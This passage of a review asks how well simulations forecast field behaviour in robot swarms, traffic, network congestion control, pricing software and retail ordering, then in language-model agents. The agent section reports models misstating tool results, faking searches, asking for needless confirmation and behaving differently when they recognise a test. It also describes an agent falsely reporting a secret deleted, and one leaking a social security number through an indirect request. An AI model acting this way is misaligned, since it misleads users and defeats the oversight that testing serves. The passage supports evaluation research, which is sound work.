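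They also compared the programs in 43,520 pairs and checked whether each simulator correctly predicted which program in a pair did better in reality. The last row of the table shows how much of the better program's real score a user would lose on average by following the simulator's prediction.

| | Original simulator | Hand-chosen altered simulator | One randomly altered simulator per program |
|---|---|---|---|
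| Median error | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Better program picked | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Average loss from wrong picks | 26% | 22% | 24% |

The altered simulators predicted scores much more accurately than the original, but they were only slightly better at picking the winner, which the original did no better than chance.

The improvement in predicted scores came almost entirely from the neural networks. Their median error in the original simulator was almost 26, which corresponds to predicting about six times the real score. The hand-chosen alteration reduced it to 1. For modular programs such as Chocolate's, the error fell from 0.1 to 0.09, and for programs written by people, it fell from 0.08 to 0.06.

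The same division explains the results for pairs. When the two programs came from different families, such as a neural network and a modular program, the hand-chosen simulator correctly predicted the better one 67 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the original simulator. When both came from the same family, every simulator was correct only 45 or 46 per cent of the time. An altered simulator can help to eliminate fragile programs, but it can't be used to choose between several of the same kind.

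To test whether the altered, hand-chosen simulator was more realistic than the original, Ligot and Birattari used both to design new programs and ran them on 20 robots. Chocolate's programs scored 29 per cent lower on the robots than in simulation when designed in the original simulator, and 25 per cent lower when designed in the altered one. For EvoStick, the drops were 81 and 86 per cent. Designing in the altered simulator therefore brought no clear benefit. It is useful as a test because the programs were not optimised in it, and it loses this advantage once designers use it for optimisation.

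The size of the alteration was almost uncorrelated with the three measures of accuracy (−0.02 to 0.03). Running each program in 30 or 50 randomly altered simulators and taking the median gave the right pick in 53.4 per cent of pairs, and using 500 was slightly worse.

Designers had produced all 1,021 programs with the same simulator, for one type of robot. Ligot and Birattari had originally chosen their alterations to imitate robot results they already knew, for two design methods and two missions. A team with a new kind of robot would have no such results to guide its choice. The alterations also left out the friction between robots that probably caused much of the trouble in the arena. They exposed programs that were sensitive to small changes, but could not show what would go wrong on real robots.

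In *Simulate Less, Expect More*, Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2023) alternated between robot trials and very simple simulations that they did not try to make accurate, and they changed the simulator based on the results of each trial. They also used the simulations to map roughly which settings produce which group pattern, and these maps guided them to settings at which real robots milled, meaning that they circled together. The study shows that a poor simulator can help engineers find a pattern if they can keep correcting it with real trials, but not that the simulator could have predicted the pattern without those trials.

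### Stop-and-go waves on a ring and a motorway

Drivers in dense traffic often have to brake and accelerate repeatedly even when nothing is blocking the road. One driver slows slightly, the next reacts late and slows more, and this creates a wave of braking that grows as it travels backwards. In theory, one automated car that responds more smoothly can absorb the wave.

A simplified calculation shows that a small error in the model of a human driver can more than double the predicted number of automated cars needed to make traffic waves fade. Suppose each human driver makes the speed swings of the car ahead 5 per cent larger, and each automated car halves them. After an automated car, it takes about 14 human drivers to bring the swings back to their original size, because 1.05¹⁴ is about 2, so waves will fade if about one car in 15 is automated. If human drivers amplify the swings by 3 per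 cent, one car in 24 is enough, but if they amplify them by 8 per cent, one in ten is needed.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, reported field experiments on this idea. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes a trial on a ring road, where cars drove in a closed circle:

1. People drove all the cars. A wave appeared, and after about 90 seconds every car was braking and accelerating periodically.
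2. One car switched to automatic speed control, with a person still steering. The wave soon disappeared.
3. That car returned to human control, and the wave came back.

Fuel consumption fell by 43 per cent, and heavy braking events, in which a car slowed by more than 1 metre per second within one second, fell by 98 per cent. Switching the control on and off in the same traffic makes it unlikely that something else removed the wave. But a ring has no junctions or lane changes, and the same cars follow one another throughout.

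In 2022, the CIRCLES project tested the idea with 100 automated vehicles on Interstate 24, a busy motorway near Nashville, Tennessee. A system of roadside cameras called I-24 MOTION tracked all the traffic, including cars that were not part of the project. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) analysed the effect of a single vehicle, in one of the four lanes, that drove differently from the rest. Speeds in the surrounding traffic varied less, both over time and between vehicles.

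This agrees with the direction of the prediction, and the open-road result matters because drivers there can change lanes into any gap that a smoother car leaves. However, an effect around one vehicle does not show how much 100 vehicles damped the waves across the motorway, whether doubling the number would double the benefit, or whether there is a minimum share below which waves return.

An open motorway also makes it hard to measure the effect of the whole fleet. On the ring, the researchers could switch off the automated car and watch the same drivers form a new wave. On a motorway, days with and without automated vehicles also differ in traffic volume, weather and accidents, so researchers need many days of each kind, or a model of what traffic would have done without the vehicles. If they use a model, part of the measured effect depends on the kind of simulation they are trying to test.

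The field results therefore don't show whether an error lies in the agents, the environment or the interaction. To find out, researchers would need to make a numerical prediction for the motorway in advance and measure the same quantity. They could then check separately how strongly drivers amplified a disturbance and how often they changed lanes.

### Emulators tuned to real internet paths

Computers that send data over the internet run congestion-control programs, which set how fast they send. If several senders together exceed the capacity of the slowest link on their route, their packets queue there, and any that arrive when the queue is full are lost. Each sender measures only its own delays and losses, but its sending rate affects everyone who shares the queue.

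Yan, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Pantheon*, measured about a dozen of these programs on real routes between computers around the world. They then built emulators of individual routes, each with only five settings: the slowest link's speed, packet travel time, maximum queue length, the share of packets lost at random, and whether packets arrive at regular or irregular intervals.

An automated search, which took about two hours on 30 machines, adjusted the emulator's settings until the programs performed much as they had on the real route. The team compared each program's average data rate and 95th percentile of delay, and defined the error as the average percentage difference between the emulated and real results. The error averaged about 17 per cent, ranging from 12.7 per cent on a wired route from California to Mexico to 25.1 per cent on a mobile connection from Mexico to California.

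On a wired route from South Korea to China, the team added the settings one at a time:

| Settings in the emulator | Error |
|---|---|
| Link speed only | 211.8% |
| Plus travel time | 189.7% |
| Plus maximum queue | 32.3% |
| Plus random loss | 17.7% |

The maximum queue size made by far the biggest difference. It determines how much delay senders can cause for themselves and others before they lose packets and slow down, so an emulator without this limit gets congestion wrong even if it models the link correctly. At 10 megabits per second, for example, a full queue of 1 megabyte delays each new packet by 0.8 seconds.

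The 17 per cent error measures calibration, because Yan and colleagues tuned the emulators on the same programs they tested. For validation, they left one program out of the tuning and then predicted its performance. The error was only slightly higher, at about 20 per cent. The emulators also roughly preserved the order of the programs on each route.

That order did not carry over to other routes. On a mobile connection from Brazil to Colombia, a program called PCC reached at least 80 per cent of the best data rate, but its delay was 20 times the lowest. On one from Stanford to California, it reached only 52 per cent of the best rate and had the lowest delay. Results also changed from day to day. When the team repeated the Brazil test two days later, the data rate of a program called Vegas was 23 per cent lower and its delay had fallen by more than half. An emulator that matched the first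 day perfectly would have had a larger error on the second day than emulators had on average.

These tests mostly ran one sender at a time. The team reports an error for only one emulator test with competing senders. In that test, three senders ran the same program on the wired route from California to Mexico, and the error was 14.4 per cent. Pantheon could not yet test different programs against one another, although different programs share real links.

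Average performance can also hide an unfair division. On a real route from Tokyo to Sydney, three senders using PCC divided the capacity in a ratio of 32:4:1. One received 86 per cent and another less than 3 per cent, which seems to contradict the fairness results in the original paper on PCC. An emulator that gave each sender a third of the same total would have matched the average data rate but missed this unequal division.

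The team also used the emulators to train a new neural-network program called Indigo. On real wired routes, it achieved one of the best combinations of speed and delay. In one trial, three copies that started ten seconds apart shared the link fairly. A version trained without the calibrated emulators did no better on any of the routes shown and did worse on some. Unlike Indigo, the evolved robot swarms failed on real hardware, although their programs also came from simulation. One likely reason for the difference is that Indigo trained on 24 artificial links as well as the calibrated ones, so it could not adapt to the quirks of a single emulator.

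### Pricing programs and German petrol stations

Many sellers now let software set their prices. Economists worry that these programs could learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each seller kept a table estimating the long-run profit from every price in every situation, and updated one entry after each round. The sellers couldn't communicate, but they learned to charge more than they would in a competitive market. If one seller cut its price, the other did the same for a while, and then prices gradually rose again.

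Such retaliation can make high prices stable. Suppose two sellers each earn €10 a day at the high price. A seller who undercuts the other earns €15 on the first day, but then both earn only €4 a day for three days before prices recover. Over the four days, the seller who undercut earns €27 instead of the €40 it would have earned by keeping its price high.

One of several objections to applying this result to real markets is the time such learning takes. Suppose two sellers use programs that choose between 15 prices and remember both prices from the previous round. Each program then faces 225 situations with 15 possible prices in each, so it has 3,375 combinations to evaluate. A seller that changed its price every hour would need 141 days to try each combination once. Reliable estimates would take many more trials, because its rival would be learning too. The seller would also lose money while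 it experimented. A company could train its program in simulation first, but the simulated rival might behave differently from the real one.

Another objection is that two programs may keep their prices high only because they stopped experimenting before either discovered that undercutting the other would be profitable. Researchers can check for this by forcing one program to cut its price and seeing whether the other retaliates. Simulated markets are also usually simpler than real ones, where demand and costs change, new competitors appear and sellers use different software.

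The main field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread. Because stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that affect their profits, the team predicted adoption from decisions at the brands' headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions at one station.

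They compared margins, meaning the difference between the price of petrol and its cost to the station. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and her co-authors give these figures:

| Market | Change in margins after adoption |
|---|---|
| One station with no local competitor | None |
| Stations with local competitors | +9% |
| Two stations, one adopts | None |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |

A 28 per cent rise in margins raises prices by a much smaller percentage. If a station earns 8 cents on a litre, the rise adds about 2 cents to the price.

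The pattern fits the simulations, because margins rose only where programs competed with each other. If the software had raised margins by helping each station estimate demand better, a station without competitors should have gained too. But the study does not test the mechanism in the simulations. It measures adoption from the outside and doesn't show whether the programs learned by trial and error, or whether they retaliated against price cuts.

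Other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discuss the possibility that a software supplier's customers coordinate through it. Two stations could then have higher margins because they bought the same product, even if neither program had learned anything about the other. The research team knew of no direct evidence that any software company or petrol brand had behaved anticompetitively.

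Researchers cannot calculate a simulation error for this case because the simulated sellers and the German stations may have used different programs, and the studies report different quantities. To test the mechanism, researchers would need access to the software, or an experiment in which one station cut its price at random times while they recorded how its competitor responded.

### A retailer's ordering programs

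*Ready from Day 1* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) directly measures simulation error for a very large group of programs at Amazon, each of which orders stock for one product. The products share limited capacity for incoming deliveries. A central planner controls total use of this capacity by announcing a cost for it, and each program orders less when the cost is high.

The simulator replays historical demand, prices and delivery times. In each simulated week, every program places an order, earlier orders arrive and customers' purchases reduce the stock. Adding up the arrivals for all products gives the total the planner needs.

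The team compared these totals with real deliveries in two studies at a major retailer, each covering hundreds of thousands of products. The average percentage error was 13.24 per cent in one study and 11.79 per cent in the other, with 95 per cent margins of 2.43 and 2.62 percentage points respectively. For a typical week with 1,000 truckloads, that would be an error of about 130 truckloads in the first study and 120 in the second.

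However, the simulator started each comparison from the real stock levels and used matching outside conditions and cost signals. The figures therefore measure how well it reproduces the programs' response to known conditions. Anyone using it to plan next year's deliveries would also have to forecast demand.

Errors in individual products probably explain little of the error in the total. Suppose there are 250,000 products of equal size, and the simulator gets each one wrong by 100 per cent in a random direction. Most of these errors cancel out, leaving an error of about 100/√250,000, or 0.2 per cent, in the total. Real products differ in size, so a few large ones could add more, but an error of 12 or 13 per cent suggests mistakes that many products share. For example, deliveries might generally take longer than in the simulator.

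Interaction between the programs is an unlikely source of error, because they respond only to the announced cost and not to one another's orders. Once the planner has fixed the costs, the programs act independently, so there is no feedback that can turn small errors in individual agents into large errors for the group. The result is good evidence about groups coordinated by a central signal, but weak evidence about groups whose members compete with or imitate one another.

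Wang and colleagues also used simulated data to train faster forecasting models and checked whether the simulator ranked these models correctly. One model adds up separate forecasts for each product, one uses only totals, and one uses a summary of the mix of products. The ranges in the table cover forecasts from one to ten weeks ahead.

| Forecasting model | Error in simulation | Real error without a capacity limit | Real error with a 20% lower delivery target |
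|---|---|---|---|
| Product mix | 6.3–7.3% | 15.2% | 11.1% |
| Product by product | 6.6–8.8% | 16.4% | 13.3% |
| Totals only | 8.6–10.7% | 22.8% | 18.1% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, although the real errors are much larger than the simulated ones. In another comparison from the same real-world study, however, the model that used only totals had errors of 9.4 to 15.3 per cent, lower than the product-by-product model's 16.4 to 20.1 per cent. The simulator therefore identified the best model, but whether it ranked the other two correctly depends on the choice of real comparison.

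Training on simulated data sometimes worked better than training on real data. In one study, the totals-only model had errors of 25.2 to 28.1 per cent when trained on real records from earlier ordering policies, about twice its errors when trained on simulations of the new policy. The real records were accurate but described how the group behaved under different rules.

The team improved some forecasts further by using a few early observations from the real system. They fitted a straight line between predicted and actual deliveries and used it to correct later predictions. This reduced the product-mix model's error from 15.2 to 9.8 per cent without a capacity limit, and from 11.1 to 6.9 per cent with the lower target. The same correction increased the product-by-product model's error in both conditions.

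### Rankings, averages and thresholds

| Case | Ranking | Average | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot swarms | Reversed between design methods, and no better than chance for pairs of programs | Far too high for neural networks, much closer for modular and human designs | Not compared |
| Traffic | Not compared | Agreed in direction | Share of automated cars needed is unknown |
| Networks | Roughly correct on each route | Within about 17% after tuning | Not compared |
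| Pricing | Not compared | Agreed in direction | Margins rose only when both stations adopted, but the cause is unknown |
| Supply chain | Best model correct, order of the other two unclear | Within 12–13% under known conditions | Breaches of the capacity limit studied only in simulation |

Rankings were least reliable when a search program had optimised the agents in the same simulator that scored them, which allowed them to overfit to it. Most of the congestion-control programs predated Pantheon's emulators, so they could not have overfitted to those emulators. This comparison is only suggestive, because robots and network links differ in many other ways.

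Simulated averages matched the field best when the simulation used plenty of real data. Pantheon's team tuned its emulators to measured performance, and Amazon's team replayed real demand. Both also measured sums or averages over many events, which allows some errors to cancel. Such measures can miss results like the 32:4:1 ratio between Tokyo and Sydney.

Verdoucq and colleagues compared a threshold measured in simulation with the same threshold in the field, using drones near Bordeaux. None of the five cases makes such a comparison. Finding a threshold in the field requires running the real group on both sides of it, including the side that produces the unwanted behaviour. On a motorway, researchers would have to reduce the share of automated cars until traffic waves returned, and a retailer would have to let deliveries exceed what its warehouses can handle.

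## How well do sandboxed tests forecast the behaviour of language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to assess its situation and choose its next action, such as sending a message, editing a file or making a payment. Developers test these agents in sandboxes. *TideSand* (2026), a paper on running sandboxes efficiently, describes one type of sandbox in which an agent can edit files, run tests and operate a browser. This sandbox keeps its files, running programs and memory from one step to the next because later actions build on earlier ones.

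| Part | In the sandbox | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The version that developers plan to release | The same version, sometimes with different instructions |
| Tools | Real programs, or stand-ins that return plausible results | Live search engines, payment systems and other services |
| Files | A copy or an invented set | Files that people and other programs keep changing |
| Users | Testers, recorded messages or a language model playing a user | People with their own aims and habits |
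| Other agents | Often copies of the same model | Agents that other people built and can change |

Connecting a sandbox to live services makes it more realistic but weakens its isolation. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) surveyed environments for language-model agents in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*. They found established methods for checking that the environments work correctly, but little research on their fidelity. They also judged the environments poorly suited to multiple agents.

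Simulated users are a known source of error. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on a standard set of customer-service tasks. Tests with simulated users underestimated the agents' success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were also more polite and asked more questions than the real ones. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), success rates in that study differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people and found that the simulated ones made the tasks too easy and gave uniformly positive feedback. Since the error can go in either direction, testers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

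### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's researchers avoid simulated users by reusing what real users wrote. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often a new model will misbehave after its release:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
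2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour and add any to the list.
4. Have a language model grade the responses for each kind on the list. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

For example, a user may have asked the current model for a train time, received an answer and then asked about the fare. The new model is given this whole exchange and answers the question about the fare, which ends the simulation.

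The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They removed identifying details and excluded business customers, conversations with attachments and users who had not agreed to this use of their data. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to false claims of having finished a task. This gave a rate for each category, whereas Zhan and colleagues, in their smart-home study, checked whether individual passes held up in the real home.

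Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. One used "challenging prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts were available for nine of the 20 categories. The other assumed that the rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

### Directions and rates

To predict whether a behaviour would become more or less common, the team compared the simulated rates of the old and new models.

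| Cases | Simulation correct | Challenging prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nine comparable categories, real rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Nine comparable categories, any change | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |
| All 20 categories, real rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 84% | Not available |

The gap between 92 and 54 per cent comes from only five cases, where the simulation was right and the challenging prompts were wrong. Three of the five concerned extremist content. The challenging prompts had produced no such content with any of the models, so they could not predict a change in either direction. The team made its forecasts without knowing the outcome in only four of the 13 cases, all for GPT-5.4. The other nine are reconstructions for earlier models.

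Forecasting the actual rate is harder. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses would be about 7 or 15. The errors for individual categories varied widely. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | Previous model's rate (the "no change" forecast) | Simulation's forecast | Real rate |
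|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation's estimate of how often this happened was too low by a factor of 21, compared with a factor of about three for the "no change" forecast.

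Across all 20 categories, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming no change. It was closer in 11 categories, but its errors in the others outweighed this. Its error on false statements roughly cancelled its biggest success, which was on tool results. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Developers can't use this pattern to choose between the forecasts, because they don't know beforehand how much each rate will change.

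The timing of the forecasts also affects how much weight they deserve. OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered, but according to the paper's appendix, the team filed two sets. It filed the first on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and filed the second on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The March forecasts were not significantly better than either simple method. The April forecasts significantly beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.006), but the team later found an error that had made those prompts look worse than they were. Correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047, which Williams and colleagues do not treat as confirmation.

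Agreement between a forecast and the real rate also depends on the grader. The same language model graded both sets of conversations, so a kind of deception it always fails to detect would be left out of both rates, and the forecast would still look accurate.

Replays are also likely to miss very rare failures. If something goes wrong once in 10 million conversations, a million replays have only about a one-in-ten chance of including it. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at one case in 200,000 messages and still uses targeted tests for rarer dangers.

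The automated search in step 3 would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. The same behaviour later produced the largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts, so a simulation can reveal a problem and still give a very inaccurate estimate of how common it will be.

### Separating environment from inputs

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users bring different conversations to the new model. Once the new model is in use, Williams and colleagues can separate these causes by replaying conversations from its own deployment as well as the old ones:

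- Environment error: the new model's rate when it replays its own deployment's conversations, compared with its real rate.
- Input error: its rate on the old model's conversations, compared with its rate on its own deployment's conversations.
- Full error: its rate on the old model's conversations, compared with its real rate.

Suppose a new model misbehaves 40 times per 100,000 responses in tests on old conversations, 80 times in tests on new ones and 50 times in real use. The old conversations make the forecast too low by a factor of 2 (the input error), and the test environment makes it too high by a factor of 1.6 (the environment error). Together, the errors leave the forecast too low by a factor of only 1.25, so a forecast can be nearly right because two larger errors partly cancel.

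For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the biggest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the simulated responses with different software than ChatGPT runs on, a mismatch it has since fixed.

The accuracy of the forecasts still depends on which conversations are replayed. When the team repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64 per cent of the time. Rates also drifted while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed between one model and the next. The team therefore suggests replaying only the most recent conversations.

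### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's next action may depend on files, websites and programs that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast, such as a leak of private data. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent, Codex. GPT-5.4 had run the original sessions, GPT-5.5 was the new model being tested, and a separate copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

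The tool simulator could draw on four sources:

- the original session, so that a repeated command gets the same result, including any temporary failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a database of tool responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

To score realism, the team showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the same opening with a real ending and a simulated one, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. A judge that can't tell them apart will pick the simulated ending half the time. This judge picked it in 11.6 per cent of cases without the four sources and in 49.5 per cent with all of them.

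That score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge and the simulator used the same model and may share blind spots, and because the team spent eight rounds adjusting the instructions of both. A simulated session can also look real and still give the wrong forecast. The original session is least helpful when the new model acts very differently, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

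A more direct check was to replay GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself. The replays produced rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones, though OpenAI describes them as only just within the margins of error. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper gives no rates from GPT-5.5's actual use to check this against.

### When a model recognises a test

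If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, the test will underestimate how often it misbehaves in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 1,000 conversations that it treats as real and in 1 of every 1,000 that it treats as tests. If it mistakes 5 per cent of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in about 9.6 of every 1,000 real conversations. A test that it always recognises will give a rate of 1 per 1,000, while a test that it recognises 5 per cent of the time will give the correct rate.

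Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or a test.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% |

The traditional tests included coding tasks, mathematics questions and scenarios designed to elicit deception from a model. They were often recognisable as tests from obvious features, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file named "solution.py". Most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

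These figures show whether GPT-5.2 could recognise a test when asked. To find out whether it had noticed one while working, the team searched its written reasoning. The model mentioned being in an alignment test (a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend) in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of alignment tests and 0.018 per cent of real conversations. It reasoned about oversight or grading in 0.84 to 76 per cent of traditional tests and 0.12 per cent of real conversations. On both measures, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

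In this comparison, GPT-5.2 replayed conversations from its own deployment. A forecast for a new model uses its predecessor's conversations, and the new model might recognise the replay more easily if the earlier responses differ from its own style.

### Why replay cannot show how a group will react

Replay leaves everything before the new response unchanged, which causes little trouble when testing a single response to a person. In a group, however, the other agents' past moves were partly reactions to the agent that developers want to replace.

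Suppose an old buying agent offered €50 for a bicycle, the selling agent asked for €70 and they settled on €60. Replaying the recorded negotiation can show that a new buying agent would open with €40. It can't show how the seller would respond, because nobody offered €40 in the recording. The seller might ask for €65 or break off the talks. If testers keep the recorded reply of €70, the new agent will be responding to an offer the seller might not have made.

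The gap widens with each additional move and agent. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, but they were forecasting rates of misbehaviour in chats with individual users. On a social platform, one agent's post may reach hundreds of others. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) describes the resulting feedback loop. Agents react to one another's posts, the platform ranks the posts by those reactions, and the ranking influences what the agents write next. Tests of single agents do not measure this loop.

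Replay can still measure how one agent responds to a given situation, and researchers can build a model of the group from such measurements. De Marzo and colleagues predicted the opinions of whole groups from individual responses, but they had measured responses to majorities of many sizes. A log contains only the situations the old group reached, and a new group may reach different ones after a few moves.

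### Simulated markets

Researchers have to run the agents together to observe their reactions. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which 100 agents shop for customers and 300 represent businesses. The data are invented, and the businesses are Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives proposals and pays for one.

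The customer's gain from a purchase is

gain = value × fit − price

where value is twice the average price of the items the customer wants, and fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If the items cost $20 on average, a customer who gets them for $18 gains $22. If the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating that the customer asked for, the customer loses $18.

When the search returned only the three best matches, the best models came close to the highest possible total gain. With an ordinary text search, the agents made worse choices when they were given more results. As the number of results rose from 3 to 100, total gain fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

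The models' preference for the first proposal they received may explain part of this decline. All of them chose it in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, and they rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. An agent that contacts many unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor proposal first and accept it, so this preference and the design of the search together lower the gains of the whole market.

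In a real market, businesses would notice that speed wins sales and might compete on speed instead of price or quality. Customers might then switch to agents that wait and compare offers. The simulation could not show either response because its agents did not learn from earlier sales. Each experiment was also run only five times, with models from 2025 or earlier, and there was no real market to compare the results with. The results are therefore good evidence that these agents can distort a market, but they don't predict how large the distortion would be.

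*When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) shows that a simulated market can give misleading results even about its own agents. In its case study, guardrails (rules meant to prevent harmful conduct) seemed very effective, but much of the effect depended on the scaffold, the software that connects the model to the market. Changing the sellers' incentives did not consistently raise or lower their profits, so the sellers may not have been pursuing profit in the way the experiment assumed. When the researchers replaced the language models with fixed scripts, the guardrails created value only against one particular kind of harmful seller.

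### Simulated societies

Most studies of group behaviour run every agent on the same model, according to *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026). Deployed agents may run on many different models. An experiment in *Emergence World* (2026) allows a comparison between single-model and mixed groups, using five simulated worlds with the same places, rules and roles. Ten agents live in each world for 15 simulated days. Four of the worlds each run on a single model, and the fifth mixes all four models.

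Another uncertainty is whether a pattern seen in one run will appear in the next. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) studies this with 50 agents that talk to one another on three simulated platforms. The agents have memories but no assigned goal. A pattern that recurs is easier to forecast, but it may still depend on the simulated platform.

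*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that groups of language-model agents matched the level of cooperation in a human experiment, although the individual agents did not behave like the individual people. Such a match may disappear when conditions change. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) states that no released system tests interacting agents against human data while also systematically varying the set-up and checking whether the models had seen the data in training.

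These comparisons concern agents that stand in for people. Forecasting what deployed agents will do requires data on deployed agents.

### Agents in live settings

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed six agents for two weeks. Each ran on its own isolated virtual machine but could use email, run commands and talk on Discord, a messaging service. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail, and the paper describes eleven cases.

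In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after the researcher approved a drastic alternative, it reset its own email program and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. A test that relied on Ash's report would have recorded a pass. In another case, an agent refused to reveal a social security number when someone asked for it directly, but disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole email containing it.

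Some failures involved several agents, including the spread of unsafe practices from one to another. After Ash described the email incident on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an agent unconnected to the study put Ash on its list of "arrests" for stealing a password. A sealed sandbox would not have included that agent.

The study can't provide a failure rate, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and did not count ordinary interactions. They say they wanted to establish that such weaknesses exist. Testers can therefore use the findings to decide what to include in a sandbox, but not to estimate how often each failure will occur.

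They also found that people started most of the agents' actions. The agents could schedule their own work but rarely did so, perhaps partly because of software faults. *OpenLife* (2026) reports a similar pattern among six agents on a live Discord server. At first the agents reacted almost only to people. As more agents joined, they reacted more to one another but still started little on their own. A simulation that gives every agent a turn in every round could therefore overestimate how active a real group will be and how quickly anything spreads through it.

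Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where agents post, comment and vote, offers observations on a much larger scale. It opened in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found about 185,000 active ones, which had written over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Their activity showed many of the statistical regularities of human online communities, with some differences.

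It is hard to say what produced these regularities. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, point out that public posts do not show how much an agent decided for itself and how much its owner told it to write. The owners' instructions are not public either. If people wrote or steered many of the posts, a resemblance to human communities would be unsurprising, and a sandbox without those people would not reproduce that resemblance. To test a forecast against Moltbook, researchers would also need to know which models the agents used and how they were set up.

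### A real market with a simulated twin

No published study appears to have used a sandbox to forecast how a group of language-model agents would behave and then measured the same group in the field. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest. In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. An agent for each employee then traded on Slack with a $100 budget and no human intervention.

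Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, and the employees did not know which one was real until the end.

| Market | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Claude Opus 4.5 for everyone | Real: people exchanged the goods |
| B and C | Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, at random | Study only |
| D | Claude Opus 4.5 for everyone | Study only |

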